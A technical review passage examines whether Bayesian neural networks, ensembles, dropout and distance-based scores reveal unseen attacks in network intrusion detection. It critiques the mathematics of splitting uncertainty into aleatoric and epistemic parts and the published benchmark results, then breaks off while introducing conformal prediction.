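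The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It then centres a Gaussian on those values, narrow in the directions where the loss rises steeply. With one weight, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 1/100, or a standard deviation of 0.1. With 5,251 weights, the full calculation needs a matrix of 27.6 million entries, so researchers often treat only the last layer as uncertain. In the example detector, the last layer has 195 weights, which reduces the matrix to 38,025 entries.

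The table compares the five methods for that detector, with ten draws wherever the method stores them.

| Method | Assumed shape of the posterior | Training | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | None | Up to tens of thousands of passes over the data per draw | 52,510 |
| Variational inference | One peak, independent weights | One run | 10,502 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with units on or off | One run | 5,251 |
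| Deep ensemble | Ten separate points | Ten runs | 52,510 |
| Last-layer Laplace | One Gaussian peak in the last layer | One run, then the curvature | 43,276 |

Prediction can be a bigger obstacle than training. In Sommer and Rügamer's comparison, recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long to run as an ordinary network, even with the work divided among ten processor cores. At that limit, a detector that scores 100,000 flows a second with one network would score 100 a second with a sampled one.

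### Measuring distance in a single pass

Some methods avoid this cost by running one network once and checking whether the flow lands near the training data in feature space. Here "features" means the values in the network's last hidden layer, not the duration and packet counts of the flow record. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe. If $f$ is the feature vector of the new flow, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features, the squared distance to the nearest class is

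$$\min_c\,(f - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu_c)$$

With a single feature, the squared distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between a flow's value and the class average. If the class has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a flow with a value of 18 is 4 standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 16.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to each class in feature space and sums their densities. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input, and the entropy of the softmax scores indicates ambiguity between known classes. The method also constrains the network during training so that substantially different inputs do not get the same features.

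Without such a constraint, a network's features can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. In other tests, keeping only the most informative feature directions raised the area by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A security team can't choose features this way for future attacks because it has no examples of them.

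### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data. If a backup job and a data theft produce identical flow records, no amount of training data will separate them without new features. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could remove it.

The usual way to separate them uses entropy, which for class probabilities $p_k$ is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. For two classes, it ranges from 0 bits when one class is certain to 1 bit when both have probability 0.5. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018 and calls it standard for selecting data to label, abstention and out-of-distribution detection.

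Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that draw $i$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average over $N$ draws. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Since $\bar p_k$ is the mean of the $p_{ik}$, that entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik} \log_2 \bar p_k$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual draws gives

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik} \log_2 \frac{p_{ik}}{\bar p_k}$$

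The right-hand side is the average KL divergence between each draw's prediction and the overall average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the draws make the same prediction. It is also the mutual information between the label and the weights: the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that would disappear, on average, if someone revealed which draw was correct. Rearranged, the equation becomes

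$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here are three cases with two classes and ten draws:

| Attack probability in the ten draws | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
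| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two flows have the same average score, so a threshold on that score would send both to an analyst. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty shows why the detector is unsure about each one. Labelling more flows like the second should help the detector, while flows like the first need better features. The third flow looks safe by every number in its row, but if it belongs to a new attack that resembles benign traffic, as the Fuzzers did in Alalawi's test, neither kind of uncertainty gives any warning.

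Talpini and colleagues note that the calculation also works for a random forest, with the individual trees in place of the draws.

### Why epistemic uncertainty might reveal new attacks

The argument for using epistemic uncertainty to flag unfamiliar traffic has four premises:

1. The training labels constrain the posterior, so plausible networks make similar predictions on flows like those in the training data.
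2. On flows unlike the training data, plausible networks make different predictions.
3. Draws from the approximation differ wherever draws from the true posterior would.
4. Mutual information measures these differences and excludes noise in the labels.

If all four hold, unfamiliar flows get high values and familiar flows get low ones. A team needs both, because it would miss new attacks that got low values and raise false alarms on ordinary traffic that got high ones. Even then, rare known attacks may look unfamiliar, since a few dozen examples constrain the networks only weakly.

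Talpini and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they describe model uncertainty as typically high for unseen inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, accept that the reasoning works when the plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, but object that Bayes' theorem does not guarantee this disagreement.

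### Agreement far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning give a simple counterexample. Suppose only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere. Once the data show which one is right, all epistemic uncertainty disappears, even where there are no data. Neural networks can represent many more functions, but the example shows that disagreement between functions has to come from the choice of model and prior.

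Draws of a common network can agree strongly on inputs far from the training data, where they should disagree. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and such a network becomes linear far from the data. Suppose a detector has one feature $x$ and its draws compute logits of $0.8x$ to $1.2x$. At $x = 1$, the attack probabilities range from 0.69 to 0.77. At $x = 10$, the logits range from 8 to 12, which is ten times as wide, but the probabilities are all above 0.999. The mutual information is therefore almost zero, even though the flow is far more extreme than any in training.

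*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports this behaviour in practice. Its fully connected ReLU networks assigned extreme probabilities to out-of-distribution inputs, with little or no uncertainty, regardless of how many points they were trained on. A Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly over functions, assigned the same inputs probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty.

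Better computation does not remove the problem. Very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference on small problems, so D'Angelo and Henning could test the posterior without approximation error. They found that the exact uncertainty of a wide ReLU network did not reflect where the training data lay. In a test on handwritten digits, some pictures of clothing had much lower uncertainty than some digits, but the examples shown are extremes and do not indicate how often this happens.

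More training data may even make a Bayesian model worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a last-layer Laplace model to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the model's detection of other objects deteriorated towards that of an ordinary network. With unlimited data on the known classes, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about which known label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether an input belongs to any known class.

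The best evidence for the defence comes from small training sets. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 500 handwritten digits and tested them on four other collections of images. Mutual information from a variational network gave areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.15 to 0.66 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. On one collection, the ordinary network was usually more confident about the foreign images than about the digits. Scores based on averaged logits tended to do better than mutual information, as one would expect if softmax hides differences as it does in the one-feature example.

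Sampling can help larger models too. Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment in which researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the Llama 3 language model. The area under the curve for out-of-distribution detection rose from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95. Izmailov and colleagues also found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did well at detecting out-of-distribution images.

These successes are compatible with the objection, which is only that disagreement isn't guaranteed. D'Angelo and Henning themselves show how to make it more likely. For example, a network with cosine activations can have low uncertainty near the training data and high uncertainty elsewhere. However, their demonstrations are low-dimensional, and they expect the link between uncertainty and data density to weaken badly as the number of inputs grows, which matters here because the example detector has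 78 inputs.

High uncertainty far from the training data can also conflict with good generalisation. A model built on the correct assumption that scans of new ports resemble scans of old ports can recognise the new scans without training on them, and its epistemic uncertainty about them should be low. D'Angelo and Henning find the same trade-off with periodic data. A prior that encodes the repeating pattern improves predictions beyond the training data, but the model's uncertainty no longer indicates that inputs there are unfamiliar.

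### Priors chosen for convenience

Researchers rarely have prior beliefs about individual weights in a detector, so they usually give every weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which is simple to compute with. The choice of prior matters most where there are no data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network with two Gaussian priors, one of which had a variance that shrank as the network got wider. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data differed vastly. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, likewise say that the prior doesn't help in regions without data, and recommend trusting predictions only close to the training data.

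Kobialka and colleagues dispute the claim that Gaussian priors on a network's weights are meaningless. A network that predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but the sum of squared weights is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so a Gaussian prior strongly favours the first. In networks with more units than the task requires, the posterior of each weight also resembles its prior. Kobialka and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with up to 10 million posterior draws, and argue that it makes the posterior less fragmented and helps explain why sampling methods have recently worked so well.

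Predictions are not very sensitive to the prior either, at least on data similar to the training data. Izmailov and colleagues varied the width of the Gaussian prior and tried two other families of priors, with similar results. They infer that the architecture matters more than the prior. Sommer and Rügamer point to several recent networks that reached state-of-the-art results with simple Gaussian priors.

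The replies defend Gaussian priors well for prediction, but they are less convincing for detecting new attacks, because two priors that predict equally well on known traffic may give very different uncertainties on other inputs. Some methods let a researcher specify how the network should behave away from the data, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that the researcher must also list the inputs where this behaviour should apply. For a detector, that would mean describing the new attacks in advance. There is also a separate dispute about whether a prior chosen this way is a probability at all.

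*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) observes that many weight settings can represent the same function, and questions whether the spread of predictions fully captures epistemic uncertainty. This matters little to an analyst, because differences in weights that never affect a prediction cannot change what to do with a flow.

### How far the approximations stray

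Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC draws as a reference and found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to it than those of standard variational inference. A team that chooses variational inference because it looks more Bayesian may therefore get a worse approximation than one that trains several networks. Huang and colleagues warn that practical Bayesian averaging does not always improve calibration on familiar data, and that even when it does, it may not improve out-of-distribution detection.

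HMC is itself an imperfect reference. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether it had run long enough by comparing independent runs, using a statistic that is close to 1 when the runs cover the same range. The statistic was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on one image dataset, but much higher for some individual weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed these HMC samples on distorted images and found that accuracy differed between runs by up to 8% on some distortions. Runs that agree on familiar images may therefore differ when the data shift, which is when a detector most needs reliable uncertainty estimates.

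In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues also raised doubts about the posterior itself. They reported that networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which concentrates more probability on the best-fitting weights than the posterior given by Bayes' theorem. This should not help if the model and prior are right. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect and attributed most of it to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images. Sommer and Rügamer agree, and add that the choice of likelihood also contributed.

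Sommer and Rügamer mainly reply that sampling has become computationally practical. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) measured about a hundred times as many operations for HMC as for variational inference. But newer samplers start from networks that have already been trained in the ordinary way, and Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from there takes about as long as the training did. In a small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match one sampling run. On a network with 11 million weights, sampling gave slightly higher accuracy than an ensemble (0.91 against 0.90) and better probabilities for the true labels.

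They concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged for a large network, and claim only that its approximation is better than the alternatives. The results, mostly on standard benchmarks, support this for prediction, but they do not show that a more accurate posterior is better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC generalised surprisingly poorly under distribution shift, despite its accuracy on familiar images.

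### The dispute over the split

Researchers disagree about whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, even when it is computed from perfect posterior draws. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a criticism from earlier work that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If the draws are spread evenly over all attack probabilities from 0 to 1, as they might be if nothing were known, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. It rises to 1 bit if half the draws are 0 and half are 1, although those draws rule out every probability in between.

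*An Isotropic Approach* splits the variance instead. For two classes, the total is $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, the aleatoric part is the average of $p_i(1 - p_i)$, and the epistemic part is the variance of the $p_i$. With five draws at 0.99 and five at 0.01, the total of 0.25 divides into 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic. This split does not solve the problem, because the even spread again gets a lower epistemic value (0.083) than the draws at 0 and 1 (0.25).

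*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists further candidate formulas for epistemic uncertainty, including one that reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. For the same five draws at 0.99 and five at 0.01, this reversal raises the epistemic uncertainty from 0.92 to 2.33 bits. Users therefore need to know which formula a detector uses to interpret a threshold on its epistemic uncertainty.

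*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the broader objection that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. If epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove, mutual information is only an estimate of it, and the estimate can be far off because it depends on the model's own predictions of future data. For example, the flow with ten draws at 0.01 has zero mutual information, which implies that the model would learn nothing from a label, but a few labelled examples of the new attack could change the prediction completely.

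They still find mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label, where it did better than total entropy. They attribute this to mutual information tracking how much the next label will change the weights, even when it predicts poorly how much uncertainty will remain in the long run.

A finite number of draws also limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are possible, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. The restriction applies when aleatoric uncertainty is at most $1/N$ bits, or 0.1 bits for ten draws. If the average attack probability is 0.01, total uncertainty is 0.081 bits. With ten draws, the epistemic part is largest when nine draws give 0 and one gives 0.1, and it is then 0.034 bits, less than half the total. With 100 draws, one can give 1 and the rest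 0, which makes all 0.081 bits epistemic. A detector that gives most traffic a score near zero is in this restricted range nearly all the time.

Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of image networks with 4 million to 41 million weights. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, and aleatoric uncertainty was often better than epistemic uncertainty at detecting three classes withheld from training. The restriction explains part of the fall in the epistemic share, since larger networks are more confident and confident predictions fall in the restricted range. Taking more draws raised the epistemic share but required more computation.

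Some researchers defend mutual information on its practical results. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the measure has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty often do not separate cleanly, but still uses it because it has worked for choosing data to label and for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a mathematical defence of separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It groups inputs that get the same spread of predictions from a model. If that spread matches how the true class probabilities vary within the group, the model's aleatoric estimate equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty for the group. Suppose a detector gives every flow in a group five draws at 0.99 and five at 0.01. The condition holds if half of those flows have a true attack probability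 of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. Like ordinary calibration, the condition depends on the mix of traffic. If flows from a new attack join the group with all ten draws at 0.01, the condition fails for that group, but the detector's output stays the same.

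## Whether Bayesian uncertainty reveals unseen attacks

Researchers can test whether a detector's uncertainty reveals unseen attacks by leaving some attack classes out of training and then measuring how uncertain the detector is about them. The test needs to measure both the share of unseen attacks that the detector flags as unfamiliar and the share of known traffic that it flags by mistake. The first rate means little without the second, because a detector that flags everything catches every unseen attack.

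### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on raw packets

Wong, Berenbeim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, ran an early test of this kind. They used packets instead of flows, so a detector would not have to wait for an exchange to finish. They discarded the headers and represented each packet's content as 1,500 numbers, one per byte. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on both CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, once in the ordinary way and once with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They then trained the models again without denial-of-service attacks, which made up 58% of the CIC-IDS2017 packets and 4% of the UNSW-NB15 packets.

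Their certainty score is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, so scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 give a certainty of 0.73. An ordinary network gives each packet one certainty. A Bayesian network gives one for every posterior draw, and these can be compared with the certainties of other packets using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to rank above another. The rule flags a packet as unfamiliar in either of two cases:

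1. Its certainties differ significantly from those of the model's correct predictions.
2. Its certainties match those of correct predictions in more than one class, whereas a familiar packet should match only one.

For the fully connected Bayesian network on CIC-IDS2017, the rule flagged 89.1% of the withheld packets at the 5% significance level and 86.9% at the 0.1% level.

Wong and colleagues do not report how often the rule flags known traffic, so the false-positive rates behind these results are unknown. They cannot be inferred from the significance levels of 5% and 0.1%, because the first part of the rule compares one packet with a whole population. If most correct predictions have a certainty near 0.9, a known packet with a certainty of 0.7 in every draw can differ significantly from them, even if many other correct predictions also score 0.7. With enough draws, the rule could flag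 far more than 5% of known packets.

Unlike in an ordinary test, a stricter significance level produces more flags in the second part, because it makes matches easier. The paper's example is a withheld packet from GoldenEye, a denial-of-service tool. The packet passed the first part with a p-value of 0.71. Its p-values for individual classes were 0.891 for infiltration, 0.047 and 0.024 for two kinds of password guessing, and 0.035 for benign traffic. At the 5% level it matches only infiltration, so the rule as described would treat it as familiar. At the 0.1% level it matches all four classes and gets flagged.

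Another result casts doubt on the 89.1%. When the researchers compared the certainties for all the withheld packets with those for known traffic, the two groups differed significantly for every model except a fully connected Bayesian network (p = 0.128).

The Bayesian networks were not consistently better at ordinary classification either. This table covers the models trained on all classes. The last two columns give the share of "benign" labels that were given to attacks.

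| Dataset and network | Multi-class accuracy: ordinary | Bayesian | Attacks among "benign" labels: ordinary | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, fully connected | 0.804 | 0.700 | 0.039 | 0.158 |
| UNSW-NB15, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.636 | 0.025 | 0.256 |
| CIC-IDS2017, fully connected | 0.776 | 0.729 | 0.446 | 0.035 |
| CIC-IDS2017, convolutional | 0.174 | 0.688 | 0.441 | 0.172 |

The fully connected networks lost 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy with HMC. The convolutional networks appear to have gained a great deal, but the figures for the ordinary networks are inconsistent. On CIC-IDS2017, the ordinary convolutional network separated attacks from benign packets 92% of the time and named the wrong attack for 18% of attacks. At least 74% of its labels must therefore have been fully correct, but the reported figure is 17%. In the run without denial-of-service attacks, the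 ordinary fully connected network has a multi-class accuracy of 0.996 and a benign-or-attack accuracy of 0.907. Both can't be true of the same packets, because a label that names the right class also correctly identifies the packet as benign or an attack.

The 89.1% is also far above the 14% to 21% of unseen denial-of-service attacks that Tran and colleagues caught in the same kind of packet data at a measured false-positive rate of 5%. The comparison is indirect because their detector was not Bayesian and their task was harder, since an unusually large share of their known packets were misclassified.

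### A Bayesian network with a distance correction

Talpini and colleagues report results at controlled false-positive rates. Their 2023 preprint compares seven models on a version of ToN-IoT, and the 2024 journal version adds CIC-IDS2017. One model is a Bayesian network that uses variational inference and ten draws per flow. The other six are an ordinary network, the same network with an energy score, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a random forest of 25 trees, a statistical flow classifier that fits a distribution to each class, and their own corrected Bayesian network.

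The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is −3.17 for the logits 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to 6.83, which marks the flow as less familiar.

The corrected network starts from an admission that a simple Bayesian network can be overconfident far from its training data. After training, the researchers fit one Gaussian to the training flows' values in the last hidden layer. They then measure each new flow's Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the centre. If $d$ is within a threshold $\tilde d$, which covers 99.5% of validation flows, nothing changes. Beyond it, they add this amount to both the total and the epistemic uncertainty:

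$$\delta(d) = 2\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d/\tilde d - 1)}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible entropy, 2.81 bits for seven known classes. A flow at twice the threshold distance gains 1.30 bits, and one at five times the threshold gains 2.71 bits. The total is capped at $\varepsilon$.

This correction imposes high uncertainty on distant inputs rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem. D'Angelo and Henning showed that the posterior need not be uncertain there. Because one Gaussian covers all the known classes, a new attack whose features fall between those of two classes can also lie near the Gaussian's centre and receive no correction.

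For the first ToN-IoT test, Talpini and colleagues withheld the three rarest classes from training: backdoors, man-in-the-middle attacks and ransomware. They then withheld six classes, and finally eight, which left only benign traffic and scanning for training. Their main measure is the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, which is the area under that part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.1. False positives include both benign flows and known attacks that the detector flags as unfamiliar.

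| Model | ToN-IoT, 3 unseen classes | 6 unseen | 8 unseen | CIC-IDS2017, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Energy score | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian network | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Corrected Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
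| Statistical flow classifier | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The Bayesian network is far better than the ordinary one in every column. However, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which needs only a single pass, does about as well as the Bayesian network on ToN-IoT and better on CIC-IDS2017, so much of the improvement doesn't require a posterior.

The random forest beats the uncorrected Bayesian network in three columns and roughly ties with it in the fourth. Across the ToN-IoT tests, the forest averages 0.73 and the corrected network 0.72. Talpini and colleagues favour the corrected network because its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.02 against 0.07 for the forest. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on three tests per dataset, and the three rarest ToN-IoT classes were unseen in every ToN-IoT test.

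The forest also has a weakness that its score does not show. With eight unseen classes, its area under the whole ROC curve is 0.797, barely above its average detection rate of 0.78 in the first fifth, so the curve must be almost flat for most of its length. The forest therefore rated nearly a fifth of the unseen flows as more familiar than most known traffic, and no practical threshold would catch them.

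On CIC-IDS2017, every method did much worse. Even the forest caught only 41% of unseen attack flows on average, while the false-positive rate reached as high as 20%.

Speed is less of an obstacle than the computational demands of HMC might suggest. The Bayesian networks took about 20 microseconds per flow, so one workstation could score a million flows in about 20 seconds. An ordinary network took about 2 microseconds per flow and the forest about 1. Training on CIC-IDS2017 took about 250 seconds for the Bayesian network and 40 seconds for the forest.

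### Calibration figures that cannot be right

Both versions of the study also report calibration on known classes, and the errors are surprisingly large. On ToN-IoT, the ECE is 0.777 for the ordinary network, 0.810 for the Bayesian network and 0.817 for the random forest, although their accuracies are 92%, 97% and 98%. The preprint calls all the models "well-calibrated (ECE and MCE < 1)" and concludes that they need no recalibration. Neither measure can exceed 1, so every classifier would pass that test.

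Taken at face value, these ECE values would mean severe and unusual miscalibration. If a forest is right 98% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 0.02 to its ECE. To reach 0.8, the forest would have to be extremely underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.2 or less, close to the 0.14 of a uniform guess among seven classes.

The CIC-IDS2017 results in the journal version point to a computing error instead. The ECE is an average gap and the MCE is the largest gap, so the ECE cannot exceed the MCE. Yet it does for all six models with reported values. For example, the ordinary network has an ECE of 0.877 and an MCE of 0.869, and the Bayesian one has 0.860 and 0.835.

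The journal version drops the remark about good calibration and reports only that the models perform similarly. The figures are not evidence that any of these detectors is well or badly calibrated. The ROC results and the accuracy-rejection curves described earlier do not depend on these figures, because both use only the order of the scores.

### Choosing which flows to label

Epistemic uncertainty can also help decide which examples an expert should label next. In active learning, a model trains on a small labelled set, selects the unlabelled examples likely to improve it most, and trains again once they are labelled. Talpini and colleagues started with 100,000 ToN-IoT flows, about 1% of the training data, and added another 100,000 at each step. They selected flows by mutual information, by total entropy or at random.

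When training flows were selected by mutual information, the Bayesian network needed about 11% of them to match the F1 score it reached with all of them. It learned more slowly when flows were selected by total entropy or at random. The ordinary network and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty needed about 35%. On CIC-IDS2017, the corrected Bayesian network needed about 9%.

This is good evidence that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps a Bayesian network learn, but weaker evidence for choosing a Bayesian network, because the random forest reached its full performance on ToN-IoT with about 10% of the flows, chosen at random. Selecting flows by uncertainty hardly improved on that.

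The savings are also smaller in practice than they appear as percentages, because 11 per cent of the training data is still about 1.1 million flows. An analyst labelling 25 an hour would need 44,000 hours, or more than 20 working years. A random starting set of 100,000 flows also contains thousands of examples of every known class, so the experiment does not show whether mutual information would find the first few flows of a new attack. Both versions say that at each step the model "is trained on the test set". This is probably a slip for "training set", since training on the test set would make the results worthless.

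### Dropout against nearest neighbours

In *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, Corsini and Yang compared Monte Carlo dropout with simpler methods on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained a network on benign traffic and three attacks at a time, then tested it on the other attacks. The dropout method flags a flow if its softmax scores vary too much between passes. One simpler method flags a flow if its softmax score from a single pass is too low. Another flags a flow if it is too far, in the network's last hidden layer, from its 25th-nearest neighbour among training flows of the predicted class. Corsini and Yang set every threshold to flag 5% of known traffic.

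| Attacks in training | Softmax score | Dropout | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing, two kinds of flood | 33.9% | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| SSH password guessing, two kinds of flood | 65.1% | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| Botnet, two kinds of flood | 61.3% | 67.2% | 64.8% |

Dropout caught more unseen attack flows than the single softmax score in two of the three tests. The advantage mostly disappeared when Corsini and Yang added a training term that pulls each class's features together. Dropout then led by 4 points and 1 point in the first two tests and trailed by 6 in the third.

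Neither method can replace the other, because each caught some attacks far better than the other did. The totals do not show these differences. When botnet traffic was unseen, dropout caught at most 0.1% of it and nearest neighbours caught 97% or more. The network's repeated passes agreed about these flows even though the flows lay far from the training data, a failure that theory suggests can occur. Dropout did better on floods from a tool called HOIC, catching 74% and 96% in the two tests where they were unseen, while nearest neighbours caught about 20%.

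Combining methods catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. An ensemble of twelve detectors, which flagged a flow if any one of them did, caught 93% to 99% of unseen attack flows, including attacks from CIC-IDS2017, but also flagged up to 36% of benign traffic. A combination of three detectors caught 92% to 97% with about half as many false positives. Corsini and Yang excluded infiltration attacks from this evaluation because neither the network nor the out-of-distribution methods handled them well.

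Attacks from CIC-IDS2017 were also easier to flag than those from the 2018 dataset, even when the same type of attack had been in training. The methods were evidently reacting to the change of network as well as to new attacks. A detector that does this may also flag harmless traffic after a company reorganises its network.

### Evidence from malware and images

Malware studies give some support to using disagreement between networks as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined how repeated dropout passes change a network's internal features as well as its final scores. They found that earlier attempts to use these features could fail because of their distance measure. With a different measure, the features improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in malware, image and language tasks.

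*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers of Windows programs on a dataset very different from the training data. Two methods that used uncertainty from an ensemble of neural networks accepted 20,097 and 20,037 wrong predictions, less than half as many as methods without it. This suggests that ensembles can help under severe shift. However, these counts must be compared with the number of correct predictions accepted, because a method can also accept fewer mistakes by rejecting more predictions overall. The shift also affected mainly harmless programs, so the result is stronger evidence about unfamiliar benign software than about new malware.

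Some of the Bayesian methods' weakness may come from the score rather than the draws. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) measures how much the largest logit varies between draws before softmax, which can obscure the differences. For networks trained with variational inference, this score detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information did. The Bayesian network in the ToN-IoT tests also used variational inference, so switching to this score might improve its results.

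Raina and Schmah found a Bayesian advantage on small sets of images, but it may not carry over to intrusion detectors, which often train on millions of flows. A detector for a small site with few labelled attacks might be closer to the image experiments.

### A 20% false-positive rate on a real network

Talpini and colleagues call 20% the maximum acceptable false-positive rate. Their version of CIC-IDS2017 contains 2,095,057 benign flows from five working days on a small test network, or about 419,000 a day. The table applies several false-positive rates to that traffic and again assumes that one analyst can clear 200 alerts in a shift.

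| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83,800 | 419 |
| 5% | 21,000 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 419 | 2 |
| 0.05% | 210 | 1 |

A single analyst could therefore cope with a rate of about 0.05%, and a large company has far more traffic than this test network. The range from 0 to 0.05% is one four-hundredth of the range that the normalised area covers, so a detector that caught nothing there could still score 0.9975. The published scores are thus of little help with the choice a busy team has to make.

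The 5% false-alarm rate used by Tran and colleagues and by Corsini and Yang is also high when new attacks are rare. If 2 flows in 100,000 belong to an unseen attack and the detector catches 70% of them, it raises about 3,600 false alarms for each attack flow it catches.

Teams can review flagged flows together, which helps somewhat. If a flood produces 10,000 similar flows, a detector that flags only 5% of them still produces 500 flags from the same source within minutes. Corsini and Yang suggest monitoring the volume of flags over time to detect drift, and a sudden rise could also reveal a flood. This approach helps least with an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password, because the whole break-in may be a single flow.

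## Conformal prediction and what an attacker does to its guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often the detector will be wrong, which neither softmax scores nor epistemic uncertainty estimates do. A team chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method turns the detector's scores into a set of labels that contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The scores don't have to be calibrated, and the detector can be any model that scores labels, such as a neural network or a random forest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data, but attackers can violate even these minimal assumptions.

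### From scores to a set of labels

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Once the detector is trained, the team takes five steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled flows that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, which is high when label $y$ fits flow $x$ badly. A common choice is one minus the softmax score of $y$.
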